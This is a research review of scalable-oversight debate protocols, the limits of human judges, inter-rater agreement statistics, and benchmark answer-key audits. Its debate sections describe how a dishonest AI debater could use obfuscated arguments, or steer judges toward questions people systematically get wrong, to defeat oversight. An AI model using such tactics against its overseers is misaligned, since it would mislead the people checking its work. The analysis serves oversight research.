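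Another of their examples uses RSA-2048, a very large number that isn't prime but whose factors nobody has published. Alice claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob can use a fast test to show that one of these claims is false, but he would have to know something about the factors to say which.

Barnes and Christiano think debate could handle this case, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They were more worried about arguments in ordinary language. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and there was no obvious way to distinguish these from honest arguments, which were also long. They had spelled out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already contained around 30 claims. The judge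 often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which they considered unreasonable to expect.

A dishonest debater can also falsely claim that an honest argument contains an error somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and nearly every step she checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough for the debaters to write out and check in full, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many errors. In terms of complexity classes, this reduces what debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can toss coins.

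They add that experts can be justifiably 90% confident of many things they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step, because the confidence comes from experience. The lay judge is weak on such a question, but having two experts argue in front of her may not help, so the remedy may be an expert judge.

### Proposed repairs

In *doubly-efficient debate*, the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Obfuscation no longer works, because an honest Bob can check every step in polynomial time, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

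The drawback, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains, is that the version of the argument that people can check may be far too long for an AI model to write, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

Human judgements vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem for uncertain judgements. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and states that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. This works only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to such shares. If they all shift by a small amount, the probability of the final verdict must shift by at most K times that amount. The number of ratings required grows with the square of K. Even for K =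 1, the published protocol requires millions of ratings of the disputed step, so it isn't yet practical, though the theorem shows that this number needn't grow with the length of the argument.

*Prover-estimator debate*, the 2025 protocol, lets Alice leave most of her argument unwritten. She breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob only has to state how likely each one is to be true, not find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks he got wrong, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she got its direction right.

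Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth and she gains little. If she does the same one level down, his estimate is off by about a hundredth.

However, Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice, by casting a little doubt on every subclaim of a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if she can find a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ times ε. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies do. About ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is about 4.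 If an argument has 40 steps and a single wrong one ruins it, ρ is 40.

If Alice can find only an unstable argument, she may lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one. An honest Bob can still win on average against a false argument, stable or not, with computing power comparable to Alice's. This requires each step to have few subclaims, because his effort grows exponentially with their number. The guarantee covers average rewards in training, so the judge may still get individual debates wrong. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists further open problems, including that an honest prover must estimate probabilities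 accurately to know which subclaim to pursue.

Barnes and Christiano had already made an exception for robust arguments, so this repair helps least with their main worry, which was long chains of reasoning in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling the mathematical steps separately, with proofs that a computer can check.

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able AI models, one of them truthful, and they work out what a judge can do with a single model. If a conclusion would survive errors in up to 1% of the human judgements behind it, the judge can check just a sample of those judgements. In one of their protocols, the sample size depends on this tolerance and not on the length of the argument. Their opening example is a contract, but a contract that one comma can ruin doesn't have this tolerance. They suggest adding robustness by taking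 the majority answer from several people. That guards against occasional slips by the raters, but a single passage can still decide whether the contract is sound.

### What the theorems take for granted

All these theorems concern questions that have a correct answer. Formally, a problem is the set of questions whose answer is "yes", and each question is either in the set or not. The theorems therefore apply to items that an unaided judge cannot check, but not to indeterminate ones.

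Irving and colleagues introduce debate with the question of where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge learns facts she had overlooked, but she still has to rank the two places herself. Someone who prefers glaciers to beaches might hear the same debate and choose differently, and neither person would be mistaken. The caffeine protocol has a similar limit, because Alice wins by predicting how many raters will see a flaw, whether or not it exists.

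In practice, some of Barnes and Christiano's physics problems could mean more than one thing, and they didn't want debates to depend on the wording. They had to settle the ambiguity outside the protocol, so they appointed a "question-definer", who explained what a problem meant without seeing the debate about it.

The theorems also assume that the judge gets the last small step right, or errs only in limited ways. Irving and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the judge may have to rule on an inference about "forgetful functors" without knowing what those are. Bowkis and colleagues add that after a hard research question is split up, some parts will still be matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about the next. Splitting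 helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

As in ordinary training, systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones, because debaters trained to win may steer towards the questions that people get wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

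UK AISI's 2025 proposal, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, would let Bob overwrite a small fraction ε of the judge's answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive errors in any fraction ε of those answers. But the size of the fraction depends on which set of questions it is measured over. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but wrong about most of the strange ones that trained debaters would lead them to.

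A reader of the proposal asked how anyone could find out the error rate without knowing the correct answers. One reply was to raise the permitted fraction until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, but this sets the fraction by usefulness rather than safety. Another was to have larger teams with more expertise and time answer some of the questions again. If their answers differ from the original ones, the first judges were probably weak, but if the answers agree, both groups may be right or may have made the same mistake.

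## What agreement between raters can and cannot show

When researchers have no answer key, they often give the same items to several judges and count how often the verdicts match. Low agreement doesn't show whether the judges are weak or the items are unverifiable, and high agreement may mean only that the judges make the same mistakes.

### Measures of agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers check 100 outputs, most of which are fine. Each accepts 90 and rejects 10, and they agree on 84, only slightly more than they would by chance. If they had each accepted 90% at random without reading anything, they would agree on about 82, because they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

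In 1960 Jacob Cohen published a statistic called kappa that corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is how often the two judges would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The two reviewers get (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each had accepted only half of the outputs, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given 0.68.

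Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of judges, even if some verdicts are missing. On a rating scale, it can count ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

Kappa can also mislead, because a few disagreements can bring it close to zero when nearly all items belong in one category. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators sorted Danish-language test questions into two categories. Pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.25. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that depends less on how common each category is, was 0.88.

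All of these statistics also depend on who the judges are, so a low figure can reflect the judges as well as the task. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. The task and guidelines stayed the same, but alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 between batches of text, mainly because of which annotators had worked on each batch.

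### Two explanations for 68% agreement

Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions that all have a correct answer. Each judge is right with probability p, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so they also agree when they are both wrong:

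agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If each judge is right 80% of the time, they agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the questions. This is the *error case*.

Now suppose the judges never make a mistake, but only 36% of the questions have a correct answer. The judges always agree on those. The other 64% are indeterminate, and each judge is as likely to say yes as no, so they agree on half of them. Total agreement is again 36% + 32% = 68%. This is the *no-answer case*.

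Better judges could bring agreement close to 100% in the error case but would not change it in the no-answer case. Correcting for chance doesn't help tell the cases apart, because kappa is 0.36 in both if yes and no are equally common.

A third judge doesn't help either, because all three would give the same verdict on 52% of the questions in both cases. The figures begin to differ with four judges, who would all agree on 41% of the questions in the error case and 44% in the no-answer case. With a hundred judges the difference is obvious, because they would split about 80 to 20 on nearly every question in the error case, while in the no-answer case they would all agree on 36% of the questions and split about evenly on the rest.

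When judges split evenly on a question, their votes can't show why, even if there are a hundred judges. The question may have no determinate answer, or it may have one that none of them knows, so that they are all guessing.

### Asking again, and asking better judges

It helps to see what happens to the verdicts when researchers ask the same judge again, bring in more expert judges or allow more time. Each cause of disagreement should produce a different pattern:

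| Cause of disagreement | Same judge, asked again | More expert judges | More time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips of attention | Often changes her verdict | Little change | Agreement rises |
| One judge's misconception | Repeats her verdict | Agreement rises | Little change |
| Guesses at an out-of-reach item | Often changes her verdict | Little change | Little change |
| Different values or readings | Repeats her verdict | Little change | Little change |

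Slips and guesses both make a judge inconsistent, but more time should reduce only the slips. A judge can be consistent and still disagree with others because of a misconception or a difference in values, and expertise should reduce only the misconceptions. These patterns are less clear in practice. For example, extra time may also reduce guesses by letting a judge look up what she didn't know, and experts may agree because they all learned the same convention.

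*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes the usual repeat test, in which raters judge some of the same items again after a delay. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six raters rescored some of the same ambiguous pictures five months later. Their new scores correlated at 0.79 with their old ones, whereas the scores of different raters correlated at about 0.67. Some of the disagreement between raters therefore came from each rater's own inconsistency, and the rest came from stable differences between raters.

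*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) tried to prevent slips. Annotators worked through sets of 20 items with no time limit and were encouraged to take breaks. Alpha still ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 across four tasks. The researchers used this test to estimate each task's inherent ambiguity, but some of the remaining disagreement could come from weak judges, because breaks and unlimited time don't give annotators skills they lack.

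The repeat test cannot detect a stable misconception, because the judge gives the same wrong answer every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models. Each student asked a model each assigned question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Shuffling the options showed that some of the consistency came from their order.

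Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found the same problem in AI judges that compare two answers. Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though the researchers showed it every pair in both orders.

### Shared errors

The 68% calculation assumed that the judges' errors were independent. If both judges tend to be wrong about the same questions, they agree more often without being any more accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two AI models accept the same false claim, based on each model's error rate and the correlation ρ between their errors. The same algebra gives the agreement between two judges who are each right with probability p:

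agreement = p² + (1 − p)² + 2ρp(1 − p)

If two judges are each right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.39 between their errors raises their agreement from 68% to 80%. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would conclude that each judge was right 89% of the time.

That correlation comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine AI judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 provide only as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

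Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of these shared errors may not be errors. If people split 55 to 45, a judge who sides with the minority may just have read the sentences differently. But Kohli found that the items that divided people accounted for only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on this dataset.

An exam with an answer key makes it possible to check whether raters who agree are also right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A few of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but most of the questions were evidently answerable, and the panel failed because its members shared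 the same weaknesses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. Choosing models from different families helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families instead of the same one, the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another way of reading the models' verdicts, that share rose slightly.

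Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. They ask each judge separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A judge who accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two judges both accept both claims, they share an error, even if the researcher doesn't know which claim is false. The test gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses judges who accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is a consistent pair of answers.

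### Agreement ceilings

If people disagree about the correct label, no AI judge can agree with all of them. Researchers therefore often compare how well an AI judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other, and treat the second figure as a ceiling for the first. They have estimated such ceilings for many kinds of judgement, including judgements of the research proposals in *TASTE* and of the conceptual arguments in a dataset called LMCA.

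An early example is MT-Bench, a 2023 test in which people and AI judges compared pairs of chatbot answers. The AI judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. When Norman and colleagues tested 21 newer AI judges on it, they found agreement of 79% to 85% but a kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but their raw figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie, and this omission probably explains much of the gap. If the three possible verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78.

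*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to professional work, comparing AI models with human professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation ranked the finished work without being told who had produced it, and each comparison took over an hour on average. A verdict scored 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The paper defined agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and an AI grader based on GPT-5. Graders who chose among the three verdicts at random would average about 56%.

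Experts rated 89% of the GDPval tasks as well specified, so unclear instructions probably don't explain most of the disagreement. But the graders also considered style, layout and relevance. They may have valued these differently, or some may have missed errors that others caught, and the agreement rate is compatible with either explanation.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses an AI grader to score AI models' replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. To validate the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether a sample of replies met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and that the grader's agreement with them fell in the same range.

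AI judges sometimes agree with human experts more than the experts agree with each other. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the model Gemma-4-31B had a macro F1 score of 0.698 against the HealthBench physicians' verdicts, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. Macro F1 gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites a similar result from MedHELM, a set of 121 medical tasks, where the correlation was 0.47 between a panel of AI judges and clinicians, and 0.43 among clinicians.

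This can happen because agreement between individual people isn't the ceiling. Suppose 80% of physicians would say that a reply meets a criterion. Two physicians picked at random would agree 68% of the time, but an AI judge that always gives the majority verdict would agree with a random physician 80% of the time, which is the real ceiling for this item. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the MedHELM panel did better than clinicians because it was more consistent, not because its judgement was better.

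The highest agreement a judge could reach with the raters also differs between the two 68% cases. In the error case, a judge who is always right would agree with each rater 80% of the time. In the no-answer case, no judge could agree with them more than 68% of the time. If an AI judge agrees with human raters much more often than they agree with each other, their disagreement can't consist entirely of evenly split items.

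Reaching the ceiling doesn't show that a judge is correct. If the 80% of physicians share a misconception, an AI judge that repeats it scores 80%, and one that corrects it scores 20%. A judge can also score below the human figure because it is right where people are wrong. According to No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, people who compare school essays agree with each other about 85% of the time and with AI judges about 80%. But the company reports that every large disagreement with the AI so far has turned out to be a human error.

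Comparing strong and weak AI judges can show whether the labels are limiting scores. On MT-Bench, where labels record people's preferences, Norman and colleagues found a kappa of 0.49 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.47 for the older Llama 3.3 70B. On JudgeBench, where labels record which answer is objectively correct, the kappas were 0.88 and 0.28. Opus is much better at recognising correct answers, so its modest score on MT-Bench is probably due more to the labels than to any weakness in the judge.

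### What lies behind the physicians' disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to explain why HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in overall strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, or on how a particular physician reacted to it.

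Physicians had separately marked which conversations contained uncertainty and of what kind. The graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was unclear, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. They disagreed on only 13.4% where medical knowledge itself was uncertain, perhaps because they could agree that a reply should admit uncertainty even if they would have disagreed about the treatment. Adding the missing information should therefore reduce disagreement, though the uncertainty categories explained only about 3% of the variation in whether graders disagreed.

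The two researchers describe the ceiling as largely structural, meaning that better criteria or graders would not raise it much. The data can't establish this, because no physician graded the same case twice. Much of the 81.8% could come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. In a study they cite, pathologists who examined the same biopsy of atypical breast tissue twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

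*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test in the style of HealthBench, compared two independent groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions. Cases with low agreement often involved replies that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. An item is ambiguous if its criterion doesn't state whether an implicit answer counts, and rewriting the criterion can fix that.

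### Estimating the answers and the judges together

In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate judges' error rates without an answer key, so that they could combine several doctors' diagnoses. Their model gives each judge a *confusion matrix*, a table of how likely she is to give each verdict for each true answer. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) sets out the calculation, which alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the judges:

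1. Start with a guess at the answers, such as the majority verdict on each item.
2. Compare each judge's verdicts with those answers to estimate her confusion matrix, and estimate how common each answer is.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer for each item. Judges who seem more reliable now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the calculation finds that Ann is right 90% of the time and that Ben and Cat are each right 60% of the time. Ann says yes to an item, and the others say no. If yes and no are equally common, the evidence for yes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the evidence for no is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of yes is therefore 80%, even though the majority said no.

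The multiplication is valid only if the judges' errors are independent once the true answer is known. If Ben and Cat learned the same misconception from the same textbook, the model counts their shared error as two pieces of evidence and may rate them as the reliable judges. In Kohli's experiments, this method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

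Dawid and Skene's model also treats all items with the same true answer as equally difficult. Item response models, which researchers use to analyse exams, add at least one number for each question. Exams normally have an answer key, but a later model called GLAD estimates the answers as well. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula for the probability that a judge labels an item correctly:

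P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the judge's ability, and β is higher for easier items. A judge with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of being right if β is 1, but only 55% if β is 0.1. If β is zero, every judge has a 50% chance. GLAD can therefore attribute a mistake to a difficult item rather than to a poor judge.

All of these models assume that each item has exactly one true answer. In the no-answer case, the judges never made a mistake, but with three judges, every combination of verdicts is exactly as common as in the error case. Dawid and Skene's method would therefore estimate each judge's accuracy at 80%. It would fit the data perfectly while treating every disagreement over an indeterminate item as a judge's error. With enough judges, GLAD could detect that 64% of the items produce coin-toss verdicts, but it would classify them as extremely difficult items that still have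 a true answer.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites evidence that managers of labelling projects often treat all labels with low agreement as errors, although widespread disagreement is more likely to mean that the instructions are ambiguous or the items contain too little information. The labels can also hide these problems. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater who considers both yes and no reasonable has to choose one if the form allows only one answer.

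In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) show how much depends on assuming a single truth. They used a dataset in which four annotators had labelled the relation between the two sentences in each of 500 pairs and explained their choices. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

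Chew and colleagues first counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus. Items they classed as ambiguous then had about nine times the odds of error of other items. Some of that difference results from their method, because they identified the ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. When they instead counted a label as wrong only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, ambiguous items had slightly fewer errors than the others.

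The apparent source of the errors also changed with the standard. Measured against the consensus, errors varied much more between items (variance 0.55) than between annotators (0.09). Measured against each annotator's own later opinion, the variance was close to zero between items and 1.41 between annotators. Neither standard is the ground truth, because both the consensus and an annotator's later opinion can be wrong.

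## Studies that re-examine disputed answers

Some researchers go back to the disputed items because votes alone can't show why judges disagree. They ask the judges for their reasons, show them other people's reasons, or bring in a specialist, then check which disagreements remain.

### Annotators who review their own labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a dataset to separate labels that were mistakes from labels that differed for good reasons. Chew and colleagues later reanalysed this dataset.

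The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. For each of the 500 pairs of sentences, they decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or did neither. They could give more than one label if they explained each, and they produced 1,933 explained labels in total. In the later anonymous review, they judged whether each explanation made sense. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

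In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither", because the first sentence gives no maximum price. A third chose "true", apparently after misreading the amounts, and all four later rejected that explanation. The fourth chose "false", because 5 cents isn't $5, and later rejected that explanation too, but two of the other three annotators thought it made sense. "False" is therefore an error under the researchers' rule, although a majority vote of the other annotators would have kept it.

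The annotators gave 878 labels, counting each label once per item, and 129 of these (14.7%) were errors. After the researchers removed the errors, the items still had an average of 1.5 labels each. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among annotators, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers dropped the explained labels that the annotators who wrote them rejected. It rose to 0.69 when they instead kept only those that at least two of the other three annotators supported. The error rate may differ in other data, because the researchers drew the pairs from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

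When someone rejects their own label, the most likely reason is a careless mistake, although they might also be wavering between two defensible readings. Like the repeat test, the procedure can miss stable misconceptions. The annotators or their colleagues rejected 153 explanations for "neither". In 92 of these cases, the annotator who wrote the explanation still accepted it, but the others did not. Some of these annotators may have misunderstood the sentences, and others may have seen a reading that their colleagues missed.

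Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether AI models could find the errors by ranking all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. A random list of 100 labels would contain about 15 errors. GPT-4's top 100 contained 46, almost as many as a ranking based on the other annotators' judgements (47) and more than one based on the votes of 100 crowd workers (35). GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores are out of date, but its false alarms are still informative. Most were valid labels on items with more than one valid answer, which means GPT-4 was mistaking legitimate variation for error, as the dataset was meant to prevent.

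### Removing one person's inconsistency

In *The disagreement deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues use statistics to estimate the answer each person would settle on if asked repeatedly, and then measure disagreement between those answers.

A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose two judges agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions, and each repeats her own earlier verdict 82% of the time. A judge who gives her settled answer 90% of the time would repeat herself this often, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. When the two judges' settled answers match, they will agree 82% of the time, and when their settled answers differ, they will agree only 18% of the time. If s is the share of questions on which the settled answers match, then:

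0.82s + 0.18(1 − s) = 0.68

This gives s = 0.78. The judges therefore have a lasting disagreement about 22% of the questions, although their verdicts differed on 32%.

If each judge repeated her verdict only 68% of the time, the same calculation would give s = 1, and all the disagreement would count as noise. Removing this noise gives a better measure of lasting disagreement, but it also removes evidence that people were guessing.

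### Letting raters mark every acceptable answer

Some disagreement arises because raters are allowed only one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. The item may lack context, or the instructions may define a word such as "toxic" too loosely. Under *forced choice*, the rater has to pick one rating anyway. The alternative is to let her mark every rating that could reasonably apply, which the paper calls her *response set*.

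Suppose three raters have to say whether a comment is toxic. The table shows two situations that look identical under forced choice.

| Rater | Forced choice | Response set, situation A | Response set, situation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| Second | Not toxic | Not toxic | Toxic, not toxic |
| Third | Not toxic | Not toxic | Toxic, not toxic |

A strict AI judge accepts only "not toxic", while a flexible one accepts both answers but picks "toxic" when it has to choose. Under forced choice, only the strict judge matches the majority in both situations.

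An AI judge's error on a response set is the sum of squared differences between the share of raters who accept each answer and the judge's own response, which counts as 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. In situation A, a third of the raters accept "toxic" and two thirds accept "not toxic". The strict judge accepts only "not toxic", so its error is (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.22. The flexible judge accepts both answers, so its error is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.56. In situation B, all the raters accept "toxic" and two thirds accept "not toxic". The strict judge's error is 1² + (1/3)² = 1.11, and the flexible judge's is 0.11. The strict judge has the lower error in A and the flexible judge has the lower error in B, even though the forced choices are the same in both situations.

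Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, nobody can work out the response sets from the forced choices unless the form tells raters what to do when several answers fit, for instance by offering "maybe" for exactly those cases.

The researchers tested the effect on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Choosing an AI judge by forced-choice agreement gave results up to 31% worse than choosing one by response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small ranked first as a judge of toxicity by response sets but seventh by forced choice. However, the human raters had made only forced choices, so the researchers modelled which answers these people would have accepted, under a range of assumptions based on how the AI judges behaved. The experiment therefore shows how badly forced choice can mislead, but doesn't establish the typical size of the error. In the simulations,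 having people rate about 100 items both ways was enough to correct most of the problem.

Response sets can help distinguish indeterminate items from weak judges. If most raters mark both "toxic" and "not toxic", the item probably has no single correct answer under those instructions. If half mark only "toxic" and half mark only "not toxic", some raters may be wrong. A rater who doesn't know the answer might also mark both, so the form needs a separate "don't know" option. The *VariErr* annotators had such an option and used it 331 times.

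### Expert questions and expert mistakes

In science, an expert who re-examines a question can often learn something that changes her answer. In 2023, Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that researchers have since used to test scalable oversight. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search wouldn't easily reveal the answers. Other specialists answered them and then compared their answers with the writers' explanations.

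*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after adjusting for problems they later recognised. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use the web freely.

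Most of the non-experts' failures must be due to weak judges, because experts did far better on the same questions. The nine-point adjustment is harder to interpret, because Rein and colleagues describe it as discounting the experts' clear mistakes, whereas *Sanity Checks* describes it as discounting questions the experts found flawed. A more careful expert could avoid such mistakes but would still need flawed questions to be rewritten. An expert may also concede too easily when she reads a confident explanation from the question's writer.

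The remaining 26% could include questions with wrong answer keys as well as questions outside an expert's specialism. GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, reduces the problem of wrong keys. Two experts are unlikely to have independently picked the same wrong option as the question's writer, unless all three shared a misconception. But the reviewers score 100% on Diamond because of how its questions were selected, so it can't be used to measure how often experts fail.

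### When the answer key is wrong

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions in many subjects. They accepted questions only if leading AI models failed them. This rule was meant to keep the test hard, but it also favoured questions with wrong answer keys.

Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer key. The models correctly answer 90% of the 950 sound questions, so only the 95 they miss qualify. On the other 50, even a right answer counts as wrong, so nearly all of them qualify. About a third of the accepted questions then have a wrong key, compared with 5% of those submitted.

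Reviewers could have removed these questions, but they didn't have to verify a question's reasoning fully if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a research non-profit that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors when it tested an agent on the exam. It then checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with its agent and independent experts, and published the audit in July 2025. According to *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a LessWrong post that quotes the audit at length, peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% of the answers. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, adds that the audit covered 321 questions and found about half of the answers supported and about a fifth dependent on interpretation.

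FutureHouse's examples have different faults. One question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after it is punctured in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, but the auditors read the pharmacy standard as allowing one hour only for vials and requiring immediate use of ampules. If they are right, the answer key is wrong, and an AI model that answered correctly would lose a point.

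Another question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson. Only five atoms of it have ever been made, chemists predict that it would be a solid, and some doubt that it is noble. The question is ambiguous because the answer depends on what counts as a gas, as noble and as terrestrial matter.

A third question is what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, and the official answer is nectar. The auditors found no such record, but the question's author may know of an obscure one, in which case the auditors were the weak judges.

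Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded to the audit that September in a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam*. They commissioned their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure for the whole exam was 15.4%. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they would keep updating.

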